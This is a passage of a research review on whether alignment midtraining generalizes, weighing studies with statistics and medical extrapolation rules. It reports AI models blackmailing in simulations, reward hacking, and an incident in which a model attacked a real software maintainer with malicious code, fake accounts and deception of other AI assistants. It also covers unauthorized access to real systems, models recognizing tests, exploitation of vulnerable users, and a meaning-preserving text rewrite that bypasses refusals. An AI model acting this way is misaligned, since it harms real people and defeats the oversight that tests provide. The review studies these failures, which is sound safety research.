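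Small details of the recipe also made a large difference. Leaving out one step, in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better, raised the rate of harmful actions from about 1% to 19%. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the team added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to simple chat tasks. Scores on the misalignment scenarios improved faster, even though the tools were never needed. These fine-tuning and reinforcement learning experiments don't test alignment midtraining itself, but they support the idea behind it, that varied material about the reasons for good behaviour generalizes better than demonstrations of one kind.

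### Contrary examples and missing demonstrations

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for where the method fails. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. A charter of seven rules determines which crew should get each run, but a clerk could ignore it and hire the cheapest crew. They trained base models on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and control models on unrelated text. They then trained both groups to do the job on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest, and tested them on cases where it was not.

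The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens of documents. The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk breaks the charter to save money, and the rate fell to 13%. With a billion tokens of documents, it was still only 17%.

Those figures describe the trained model's behaviour. The effect of the documents is the difference between the trained model and the control models, which also became greedier.

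| Model | Documents / control, no contrary examples | Effect | Documents / control, 2% contrary | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 65% / 22% | +43 | 9% / 8% | +1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75% / 43% | +32 | 5% / 10% | −5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 90% / 37% | +53 | 13% / 5% | +8 |

Measured this way, the contrary examples still removed nearly all of the benefit. Direct examples were much more powerful than documents. When the team gave the control models 164 examples that favoured the charter, their rates rose by 40 to 43 points, about as much as 50 to 190 million tokens of documents had achieved. One GLM model followed the charter 90% of the time and another followed it 13% of the time, but their answers to questions about it in conversation showed about equal knowledge and endorsement, so a test made up of such questions would have missed the difference.

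A separate experiment tested whether documents can teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates. This time, the fine-tuning examples always followed the charter but used only five of its seven rules. On cases that depended on the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. Gemma 3 27B did so 37% and 26% of the time. Baines and colleagues call this weak generalization. A model that follows a safety rule only about half the time is not much use, but GLM-4.5-Air's 34-point gain is as large as the one on Tice's textbook questions, so the disagreement is partly about what standard to apply.

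Even that gain depended partly on documents that showed clerks applying the missing rules. When the team replaced those documents with general descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. This matters because developers hope to use midtraining for situations they can't demonstrate anywhere.

Reinforcement learning gave less encouraging results than fine-tuning. In a Gemma 4 model that answered without reasoning first, the documents added only about 8 points. A version that reasoned first often considered the charter's rules, and sometimes quoted them, but still hired the cheapest crew. In another invented setting, a fictional version of Python, fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air on demonstrations of some of the new rules reduced its use of the others from 75% to 50%. The control model hardly used those other rules, so the documents still had a large effect. Nearly all of these results come from single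 training runs.

#### Repeating the earlier experiments

Baines and colleagues also repeated Li's work, and the main agentic result held up. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B themselves, harmful actions fell from 44% with fine-tuning alone to 6% when documents were added. When 2% of the examples contradicted the specification, the rates were 65% and 31%. The model trained with documents was now about five times as likely to do harm, but the documents still lowered the rate by 34 points, compared with 38 before. In the trading world, the same share of contrary examples had almost erased the effect. With 20% contrary examples, the model trained with documents was back at its original rate of misbehaviour.

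The cheese experiment gave more mixed results. The team ran it on six small models with both explanations, affordability and America, and estimated how far the combined effect of the documents and the fine-tuning exceeded the sum of their separate effects. The 12 estimates ranged from −4 to +20 points. Seven were significantly positive, one of them only just, and the other five were not significant.

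These 12 results share a design and a scale, so averaging them makes sense. A random-effects calculation that weights the published estimates equally gives an average of 5.9 points, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 10.6. The standard deviation of the true effects is about 7 points, but this includes differences between training runs, because each case had only one run. For a new model and value, the prediction interval is −10 to 22 points, and the combination would be counterproductive in about one case in five. Li's original demonstration used four seeds but only one small model, so it could not have shown this variation between models.

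### What might explain the disagreement

The table sets the five studies side by side, with each effect measured against a comparable model that did not get the documents.

| Study | Documents | Later training | Model | Test and its distance from the documents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Scenarios of AIs behaving well | Chat fine-tuning with some safety data | 6.9B, from scratch | Two-option questions; near | Bad choices 34% → 9% |
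| OpenAI | The same scenarios | Reasoning, no safety training | Similar to o4-mini | Questions, chat, agentic; near to far | Clear gain, mixed, none overall |
| Li and colleagues | Discussion of a specification | Conversations that follow it | Two Qwen 32B models | Agentic; new format, related motives | Harmful actions 48% → 5%, 14% → 7% |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution documents and stories | General chat; harmlessness training in some runs | Claude models | Agentic; far | Blackmail 65% → 19% |
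| Baines and colleagues | Rules for an invented job | Examples of the job, some contrary | Gemma and GLM | Same job, new cases; near | Rule-following 37% → 90%, or 5% → 13% |

Each column after the first could contain a moderator, and experimental evidence indicates that most of them matter. The effect fades with distance across OpenAI's three versions, which use the same models and change only the test. The contrary examples show that later training matters. The type of document also matters, since removing demonstrations or adding explanations changed the results within single studies. The model matters too, because the same recipe made a difference of 43 points on one Qwen model and 7 on the other.

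These experiments can't explain why OpenAI found no overall effect on agentic tests when Anthropic found a large one on blackmail. The two studies differ in their documents, later training, base models and choice of tests, and any of these could be responsible. Five studies are too few for a meta-regression with even one moderator, let alone four that change together. To separate the effects of these differences, researchers would have to train the same base models on both sets of documents, follow each with both kinds of later training, and run all the tests on every combination.

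Two newer studies strengthen the case for later training as a moderator, although both started from models that had already had post-training. Models that learn to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, can start to misbehave more widely. Hoping to prevent this, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a Llama model on 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable. The model came to approve of reward hacking in conversation, but after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it misbehaved more widely than models without the documents. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents.

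Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained an open OpenAI model on documents about a constitution, followed by matching fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Halfway through this second stage, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same amount of reward training. By the end, the two rates were about equal. The model argued that its rules did not apply in 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original. Even before the second stage, the constitution training had not reduced harmful actions on the agentic misalignment scenarios, and two of its three versions did somewhat worse than the original model. That is hard to reconcile with the large gains in the two May studies, unless the starting model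 or the content of the constitution matters a great deal.

### Why a pooled average would mislead

A reviewer could convert the five studies' results to percentage points and average them, but the average would depend on which result the reviewer chose from each study. It is 36 points if the reviewer uses the largest effects in the main comparisons (36, 43, 46 and 53 points) and enters zero for OpenAI's agentic tests. It falls to 17 if the reviewer instead uses Tice's models after post-training, Li's Qwen3 result and GLM-4.5-Air with contrary examples. Even the favourable set has a prediction interval so wide, from −28 to 99 points, that it excludes almost no result.

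The outcomes are all reported as percentages but otherwise have little in common. They include picking the better of two printed answers, refraining from blackmail and hiring the right crew. A low starting rate also limits how much a model can improve, since one that misbehaves 14% of the time can't improve by more than 14 percentage points. Odds ratios would ease that problem but would not make the behaviours the same.

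The standard errors are just as problematic. Only Li's main comparisons average several full training runs, so for the other studies nobody can tell how much of an effect comes from the method and how much from chance variation between runs. A common-effect average would give the most weight to the study with the most test questions.

The studies aren't independent either. OpenAI used Tice's documents and questions. Three people worked on both May studies, which share a family of tests, and Baines repeated part of one of those studies. The groups also had different aims, since Anthropic was refining a recipe until it worked and Baines was looking for conditions under which it would fail. An average of their results would therefore depend as much on how many researchers chose each aim as on the method.

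### What supporters reply

The main reply to the negative results is that they come from weaker training recipes. Tice's documents are short accounts of AIs in test-like scenarios, with nothing about a particular model's values. OpenAI limits its conclusion to documents of this kind, is still hopeful about other kinds, and adds that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Quantity alone seems unlikely to explain the results, because Anthropic saw gains from 14 million tokens of stories. Document quality is a more plausible explanation, given how much one rewriting step mattered for the advice data. Baines and colleagues also acknowledge that leading companies probably have better methods than the published ones their study copied.

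Supporters can also say that OpenAI tested only half of the method. In Li's experiments, neither the documents alone nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the result of combining them. A model that goes straight from documents to mathematics and programming gets no training in carrying out the behaviour that the documents describe. This seems a fair objection to treating OpenAI's result as a conclusive test of the combination, though Anthropic got its blackmail result with only general chat examples after the documents.

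Arguably, nobody promised that the method would withstand contrary training. Kutasov and colleagues say outright that their methods are no replacement for good reinforcement learning, and they don't believe the methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack where training rewards it. Baines answers that real training data will always contain some contrary examples, and that 2% is not many. Both points can be right, because the method may improve a clean training process and still offer little protection against a flawed one.

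Kyle O'Brien, one of Tice's co-authors, takes a similar middle position in online comments. He thinks there is preliminary evidence that simple midtraining helps today's models a lot. But he says it did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on harmful advice. He adds that his team's attempt to fix this has had modestly positive results but isn't ready for use in real products.

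If results depend on the details of the documents, as the reply about weaker recipes implies, then success at Anthropic is evidence for Anthropic's recipe but weaker evidence for alignment midtraining in general. Anthropic has used its techniques in every Claude model since Opus 4.5, and the models improved, but it also changed much else in their training. Kutasov and colleagues themselves ask for replication at other laboratories.

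### Which of the four claims the evidence supports

Claim 1, that the method helped on particular benchmarks, is well supported for several of them. The strongest evidence is for agentic misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B, where two groups trained their own models and found effects of 43 and 38 points. The claim fails for OpenAI's agentic tests taken together.

Claim 2, about the average over similar tasks, holds if "similar" means more questions like Tice's. There are 1,503 such questions without matching documents, and the effect went in the same direction in a much larger model. For alignment tests in general, the results so far don't show whether the average effect is positive or negative once a model has had extensive reasoning training.

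Nobody has shown that the method helps on most new tasks (claim 3). OpenAI ran the widest range of published tests, and in those tests documents about good behaviour had no consistent advantage over documents about bad behaviour. Anthropic's audit is also broad, but it covers one company's models and mostly yields summary scores.

Claim 4 should name the domain where it applies. Training on stories about kind and honest AIs reduced blackmail in a simulated company. This is real transfer, since the stories differed considerably from the test scenario, and a developer with Anthropic's recipe and models has good reason to expect the same result in similar scenarios. But when studies tested whether this kind of training keeps a model honest while later training rewards cheating, the model learned to cheat anyway, so a developer has no such reason to expect it to work there.

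## Safety-relevant domains that no benchmark represents

A prediction interval covers new tasks of the same kind as those tested. Claim 4 is about a named domain, and in the domains that matter most for safety, people usually know beforehand that the tasks differ from the tests, so the two are not exchangeable. For example, an agent working on a company's servers can do real damage, may run for days, and may meet people who want it to misbehave, while most alignment benchmarks are much shorter and simulate the consequences.

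*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) gives a formal account of when comparisons between alternatives, such as language models, generalize. It divides a study's conditions into fixed and random factors. Researchers sample the levels of a random factor, such as the scenario a model faces, and their claims to generalize cover only other levels of the random factors. If every scenario is a simulation, simulation is a fixed factor, and the results support no claim about scenarios with real consequences.

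Suppose an alignment method reduces harmful actions by an average of 30 points across ten simulated scenarios, with negligible chance error and a standard deviation of 5 points in the true effect across scenarios (τ). The prediction interval for a new scenario runs from 18 to 42 points. If the method works 25 points less well wherever the consequences are real, its average benefit there is only 5 points, and it increases harmful actions on about one task in six. Testing another hundred simulated scenarios would narrow the interval to 20 to 40 points without making it any more accurate for real tasks. Simulated scenarios alone can't show whether the method works worse, equally well or better when the consequences are real.

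### An attack that the model itself called harmful

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally observed how models behave when their actions have real consequences. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, using several models with internet access on and some safety filters off. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its own model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

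The testers had assumed that alignment training would transfer. They had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, and the trade publication Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's earlier work with a summary. The team took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue, with simulated tools and no internet access, or asked it whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

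With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. After the team added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples (12%, with a confidence interval from about 3% to 31%). Before the explicit prohibition, making the stakes clearer changed the model's answers but had no visible effect on its actions.

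A benchmark of direct questions would therefore have rated Mythos 5 as much safer than it was. Baines and colleagues found a similar gap in their invented trading world, where two models gave similar answers about the charter but followed it at very different rates. In the AISI comparison, six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of the gap depends on the question, though, and it was clear in just three models when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real.

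Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may generalize less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They add that testing this would require detailed information about the training. The incident doesn't measure the effect of that training, because nobody ran the same challenge on a comparable model without it. Such a model might have attacked in most of the 43 runs. The conditions were also unusually provocative. According to AISI, a configuration error had left the challenge without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive attempts. Nine in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack in ordinary use. But the results are strong evidence against inferring what a model will do on a long task from what it says in conversation.

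### Long tasks and repeated attempts

Even a perfectly consistent method can have very different effects on tasks of different lengths. If an agent has a chance p of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of doing so at least once in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a method halves p from 0.1% to 0.05%, the chance of at least one harmful action falls from about 1% to 0.5% in a 10-step task, but only from over 99.9% to about 99.3% in a 10,000-step task.

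| Steps | Harm without the method | Harm with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.6 points |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 39.3% | 23.9 points |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0.7 points |

As tasks get longer, the benefit grows, peaks, and then almost disappears, so a laboratory that tested only tasks of 10 and 100 steps might wrongly expect it to keep growing.

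In real tasks, later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that wrongly concludes that its target is fake may write this into its summary, and every later step then starts from the error. A test that ends after 20 steps does not measure errors that build up over a thousand.

The table also applies to an adversary if each step is read as an attempt. Halving the success rate of a single attempt gives almost no protection against someone who can make 10,000 attempts. A skilled adversary will also look for inputs that the alignment training didn't cover, rather than repeat one attempt.

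*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind *Model Spec Midtraining*) tested how well alignment holds up under one such change of input. The researchers rewrote text using fixed, reversible rules that keep its meaning but make it look unlike any natural language. They taught models to work with the rewritten text, by fine-tuning or by putting examples in the prompt, and compared each model's performance on ordinary and rewritten versions of three ability benchmarks and a set of harmful requests.

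| Model | Largest change on an ability benchmark | Harmful answers, ordinary text | Harmful answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 9.7 points | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.3 points | 2.3% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.0 points | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.3 points | 3.7% | 67.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.3 points | 80.3% | 78.0% |

When requests were put in the rewritten form, the rate of harmful answers rose by 61 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 41 points for Gemini, several times the largest change in ability. Llama's ability changed by 15 points, but this was an improvement, so it kept its abilities but refused less often. Qwen's result is less clear because it almost entirely lost the ability to solve school mathematics problems in the rewritten form. Mistral already answered most harmful requests in ordinary text, so it had little alignment to lose. Claude 4 Sonnet's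 rate of harmful answers rose only from 0% to 12%.

The teaching step complicates these results. In the main fine-tuning experiments, a tenth of the examples were harmful ones in rewritten form, which would be expected to weaken refusals. Llama trained only on harmless examples still gave harmful answers to 40.3% of rewritten requests and 1.7% of ordinary ones, so the harmful examples explain only part of the gap. Fine-tuning also changed how the models handled ordinary text, which is the baseline for the comparison. On ordinary text, it lowered GPT-4.1 mini's MMLU score from 79.3% to 62.7% and raised its rate of harmful answers from zero to 13.3%.

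The pattern extends beyond refusals. Rewriting the text raised the rate at which GPT-4.1 mini agreed with users' mistaken views from 56.0% to 70.3%, and the rate at which it chose answers that matched a stereotype from 7.3% to 28.7%. Ability and alignment did not carry over together, so on this evidence developers can't use cheap ability tests in a new setting to check whether alignment training would work there.

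### Rare failures

The worst failures may be too rare to appear in any ordinary benchmark. A model that behaves well in all of 1,000 independent trials could still fail in 0.3% of cases, by the same counting bound as for tasks. At a million tasks a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day.

Measuring a method's effect on rare failures is harder still. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 runs, and a method halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a laboratory would need between four and five million runs of each model. Researchers therefore test in scenarios that provoke failure more often, and have to guess how the effect carries over to the rare failures. If a method cuts misbehaviour in such scenarios from 20% to 1%, the odds ratio is 0.04, which would turn one failure in 100,000 into one in 2.5 million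 if it also applied there. But the rare failures may have different causes, in which case the method might not affect them at all.

Searching the records of past runs is an alternative to testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

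All four cases come from tests built by one partner, in which an error had connected the model to the open internet. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no such opportunity, so the ratio of about one in 120 million is not a failure rate. A useful rate would divide by the number of runs in which the model could have caused this kind of harm, which is hard to count.

### Models that recognize tests

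Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines the comparison between tests and real use more directly than the other differences. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test, and let r₁ and r₀ be its rates of misbehaviour when it does and doesn't. The measured rate is then

a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it recognizes the test and in 30% when it doesn't. If it recognizes one test in five, the measured rate is 24.4%. Now suppose training leaves both rates unchanged but teaches the model to recognize nine tests in ten. The measured rate falls to 4.8%, an apparent improvement of almost 20 points. If the model never suspects a test in real use, it still misbehaves there 30% of the time, as it did before training. Training on situations that resemble the tests is an obvious way to produce this result.

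Dropping the runs in which the model mentions a test doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The remaining runs are also a selected group, probably the most realistic or least demanding, and this group will differ between the original model and the trained one.

This problem arose with the newest models in the AISI investigation. Claude Opus 5.5 made no attacks in the replayed incident, but after reading its reasoning, Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from greater awareness that the test was about alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognized the simulation too often for its results to be trusted. A model can therefore become harder to assess as it gets better at noticing signs that a test is artificial.

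A model that suspects a test of its alignment tends to behave well, but one that decides its targets are simulated may attack them, and the targets may be real. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The team compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one it found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In the four incidents that Anthropic described, Claude's instructions included the statement that it was in a simulation without internet access.

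When a model suspects it is in an alignment test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. But misbehaviour is still informative when a model believes its targets are simulated, because models sometimes believe this about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure.

### When an effect can be recomputed for a new setting

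Warnings about such differences are common. For example, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists threats to external validity that include short artificial tasks and deployment contexts that differ radically from the study. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that researchers mostly cite threats and rarely state the assumptions that would justify carrying a result over. They work out those assumptions for applying an effect measured by experiment in one population to another. The effect is transportable if the experiment and observations of the target population together determine its value in that population.

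In their opening example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and researchers want the effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that the experimenter sets the treatment to x, z is age, and the star marks New York. The formula sums the Los Angeles results over all ages, weighting each age's result by how common that age is in New York.

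To find out whether such a formula exists, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, then add a marker, S, pointing to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving out a marker is a substantive assumption that the mechanism is the same. The formula above is valid if the pretreatment variables z are S-admissible, meaning that once z and the treatment are known, S provides no further information about the outcome. Age is S-admissible if the cities differ only in their residents' ages. If S points directly at the outcome, no set of variables is S-admissible, and if S points at everything, the Los Angeles trial is no help.

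The data alone can't show where the markers belong. Suppose the researchers didn't record age but have scores for language skills, which vary with age and don't affect the treatment or the outcome. The scores differ between the cities. If the ages are the same and New Yorkers acquire the skills earlier, the effect measured in Los Angeles applies to New York unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, the effect has to be adjusted for age. Both explanations fit the same data, so the researchers have to choose between them using what they know about the cities.

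#### Applying it to Anthropic's documents

Training on Anthropic's constitution documents and stories reduced blackmail in a simulated company. Suppose a developer wants to know the effect of this training on agents that work for days on a company's real systems, and that task length is the only difference. If the method prevents harm in 40% of short tasks and 10% of long ones, a test with nine short tasks for every long one gives an average benefit of 37 percentage points. Reversing the mix gives 13 points. The developer could get the real mix from usage records, but couldn't get the effect on tasks that last for days from the blackmail scenario. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) advises researchers whose data don't cover the full range of a moderator to report the range they did cover, since it limits where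 the result applies.

Evaluation awareness needs a different formula because the training may change it. In a similar case from Pearl and Bareinboim, a drug affects heart disease partly through cholesterol, so the weights must come from cholesterol levels in the target population under the drug, P\*(z | do(x)). For the documents, the weights must come from how often the trained model represents real use as a test. Developers can estimate this only from the model's statements or internal signals.

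The model's stated belief may be as misleading as language skills were for age. When Järviniemi and colleagues added evidence that the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 changed its answers but continued its attacks. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reached whatever conclusion let it continue the task. If so, its plan to attack partly shaped its stated belief, and weighting by that belief would give the wrong answer.

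Unlike a patient, a language model with the same weights and settings responds to the same input with the same probabilities, whether the input comes from a test or from real use. The markers therefore only have to point at the inputs, so the complete input is S-admissible. But long inputs almost never repeat, so researchers have to summarize them by a few features, such as length, stakes and apparent realism. Nobody has shown that any short list captures everything that matters for the effect of the documents.

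One could object that such demanding requirements will almost never be met. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, in which any variable might change the effect, and that stronger assumptions, such as additive effects, would allow more results to carry over. They also argue that the analysis is useful when knowledge is incomplete, because it identifies what is missing. For the documents, the missing pieces are experiments on longer tasks and better measures of evaluation awareness, neither of which another hundred short simulated scenarios would provide.

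### When only the direction has to hold

A developer may only need to know that a method helps in the target domain, not how much. Political scientists have a test for this weaker claim, called sign generalization. Researchers deliberately vary the people, treatments, outcomes or settings in their study so that the effect in the target should lie between the smallest and largest effects they measure, which is called the range assumption. If this assumption holds and the true effect is positive in every variation, it must be positive in the target too.

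The test calculates a one-sided p-value for each of the K variations and requires all of them to be below 5%. It needs no correction for multiple testing, because a single failure blocks the conclusion. A more flexible version tests whether the effect is positive in at least r of the K variations. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the one in position r by K − r + 1. The adjusted p-value is the larger of this product and the adjusted p-value for the previous position.

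In the six-benchmark example, the adjusted p-value is 0.001 for at least four positive effects and 0.50 for at least five. The results therefore support a benefit on at least four of the six benchmarks. They don't establish whether the method would help or harm in a new setting, because even under the range assumption the effect there could be anywhere from −3 to +8.

For Anthropic's documents, the available variations are the misalignment scenarios, the questions about the constitution and the automated audit. The documents helped on all of them, but a formal test would need p-values that account for differences between training runs. A bigger obstacle is the assumption that the target lies within the range of variations tested. Researchers can test tasks both shorter and longer than the ones they care about, but they can't do the same for real consequences, because no test can be more realistic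 than actual use and deliberately exposing people to a possibly harmful agent would be unethical. If every variation is a simulation, actual use may well lie outside the range.

Adding other groups' versions of the method to the variations doesn't help, because the sign then already changes, as it did for some of Khursheed and colleagues' constitution-trained models.

The range assumption can fail even between settings that look closely related. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated advice settings adapted from the same earlier study. The models were rewarded for satisfying simulated users, half of whom were easy to exploit, for instance because they wanted encouragement for a harmful habit. The researchers measured how much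 more harmfully each model treated these users than the others.

Larger models exploited vulnerable users more when the model acted as a general chatbot giving advice (a rank correlation of +0.81 between size and exploitation) and in political conversations (+0.72), but less when it acted as a life coach (−0.84). Someone who had seen only the first two results might have expected the third correlation to be positive too. Further experiments showed that the reversal came from details such as the role given to the model and whether the prompt stated a user's vulnerability or left the model to infer it.

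Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become exploitative. A benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, predicted exploitation well in the general advice setting, where safer scores correlated with less exploitation (−0.87). In the life-coach setting the correlation was +0.31, which with 11 models is compatible with no relationship. These results concern model size and benchmark scores, not the effect of an alignment method, but they show that a correlation can change sign within one family of safety tests.

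The political scientists Slough and Tyson show that replication does not in general reveal whether a finding has external validity, and that it can mislead when researchers pay too little attention to how the studies differ in design. For example, ten laboratories could all find that a method reduces blackmail in simulated companies. If the models recognized the simulation in all ten, the agreement would be weak evidence that the method works in a real company.

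## What evidence to require before assuming transfer

Doctors often have to treat patients unlike those in any trial, so medical reviewers and drug regulators have written rules about how far a trial's results extend and what to check afterwards.

### How medicine rates inconsistent and indirect evidence

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, from high to very low. Reviewers lower the rating for several weaknesses, including inconsistency (unexplained variation between studies) and indirectness (a mismatch between the studies and the question).

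*Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) describes how reviewers should assess inconsistency between study results. Before seeing the results, reviewers write down a few possible explanations for variation, ideally three or fewer, and predict which group will show the larger effect. They then check whether the estimates differ widely and whether their confidence intervals overlap. If the estimates conflict, they compare them with a threshold, either zero or the smallest effect that matters. They lower their certainty rating if a substantial share of the estimates fall on each side of the threshold and none of the proposed explanations is credible.

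Predicting the direction of a difference in advance makes it harder to explain variation after the fact. One review predicted that early HIV treatment would work less well in tuberculosis patients with very low immune-cell counts. The difference was in the opposite direction, though not statistically significant (p = 0.12). If the reviewers had predicted only that the groups would differ, they could have presented this result as weak support.

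In the six-benchmark example, the procedure's result depends on the threshold. Five of the six effects are above zero, so a reviewer using zero would probably not lower the rating, but only four are above 2 points, so a reviewer using that threshold might. Neither count measures the risk on a new task. Siemens and colleagues point out that GRADE's latest guidance on inconsistency leaves out prediction intervals. GRADE also never lowers the rating for inconsistency when there is only one study. A standard for training methods shouldn't copy that rule, because a laboratory could avoid the penalty by running a single benchmark.

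*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) bases judgments of indirectness on how likely the effect in the target is to differ substantially from the effect in the studies. If the studies include both old and young patients, reviewers can test whether age matters. If nearly all the patients are young, reviewers have to reason from biology or from similar diseases, which Guyatt and colleagues call "less secure". Reviewers usually lower the rating by one level for a serious mismatch and two for a very serious one.

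Doctors can apply a trial's results to patients who were not in it without worrying much about how those patients differ, mainly because relative effects seldom vary much from one group to another. Nobody has established a similar regularity for training methods, and the large differences between base models and between tasks suggest that there isn't one.

Guyatt and colleagues are much more cautious about surrogate outcomes, which are measurements that stand in for what patients care about. They lower the evidence rating by two levels when calcium and phosphate levels stand in for fractures in people with kidney failure, but may lower it by only one for bone density, a closer surrogate. A model's statement about what it would do is a surrogate for what it does, and the AISI incident suggests that it can be a poor one.

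Even strong direct evidence can become indirect if the target changes. Randomized trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19. The omicron variant then emerged with changes to the protein that the antibodies attach to, and in laboratory tests the drugs neutralized it much less well. Because there were no trials against omicron, a World Health Organization panel had only the earlier trials, which it judged to be very indirect evidence, and it strongly recommended against the drugs. A new base model or a new way of using agents could similarly make earlier results on a training method out of date.

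### From adults to children, and from one tumour to another

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024) covers using adult trials to support approving a drug for children. The FDA's *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024) announces the same guidance for the United States. Extrapolation depends on how similar adults and children are in the disease, in how the body handles the drug, and in the response to treatment. Under the guideline, similarity is a matter of degree, and regulators want more evidence from children when it is less certain.

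A company first reviews what it knows about each kind of similarity, lists the gaps, and plans studies to fill them. For some seizures, adults and children are so alike that the company may only need to find the dose that gives children the same drug levels in the blood as adults. When more is uncertain, it may need a randomized trial in children. Most heart failure in adults has different causes from heart failure in children, but one type, dilated cardiomyopathy, is similar in both, so the company can extrapolate only for that type.

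The new studies have to test the assumptions that justified extrapolating from adults. They can be smaller than usual, and their analysis can draw on the adult data, but the company must also report results from the children's data alone. If the children's results disagree with the adults', the company may have to give the adult data less weight. Some safety questions, such as effects on growth, may need years of follow-up after approval.

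Requiring too much evidence also has a downside. Regulatory Focus (2024) cites a gap of 7 to 10 years between approving a drug for adults and adding information about children to its label. The guideline's planners blamed this gap on differing rules for extrapolation.

American approvals of cancer drugs regardless of tumour site rely more heavily on mechanism. In 2017 the FDA approved pembrolizumab for any advanced solid tumour with a particular fault in DNA repair. The evidence came from five trials without control groups, which included 149 patients with 15 types of cancer. Tumours shrank substantially in about 40% of the patients. Ninety of the 149 had colorectal cancer, which left an average of about four patients for each of the other 14 types, far too few to show that the drug worked in each. The argument for extending the result was that tumours with this fault accumulate many mutations,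 which make them easier for the immune system to recognize once the drug has released a brake on it. The FDA made the approval conditional on later confirmation and granted full approval in 2023.

Tumours that share a mutation don't always respond to the same drugs. In 2022 the FDA approved the drugs dabrafenib and trametinib, used together, for solid tumours with the BRAF V600E mutation, but excluded colorectal cancer. Colorectal tumours can carry the same mutation, but they have another way to reactivate the growth signal that the drugs block. Researchers knew this because they had tested similar drugs on colorectal cancer and seen poor results.

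### A graded standard for training methods

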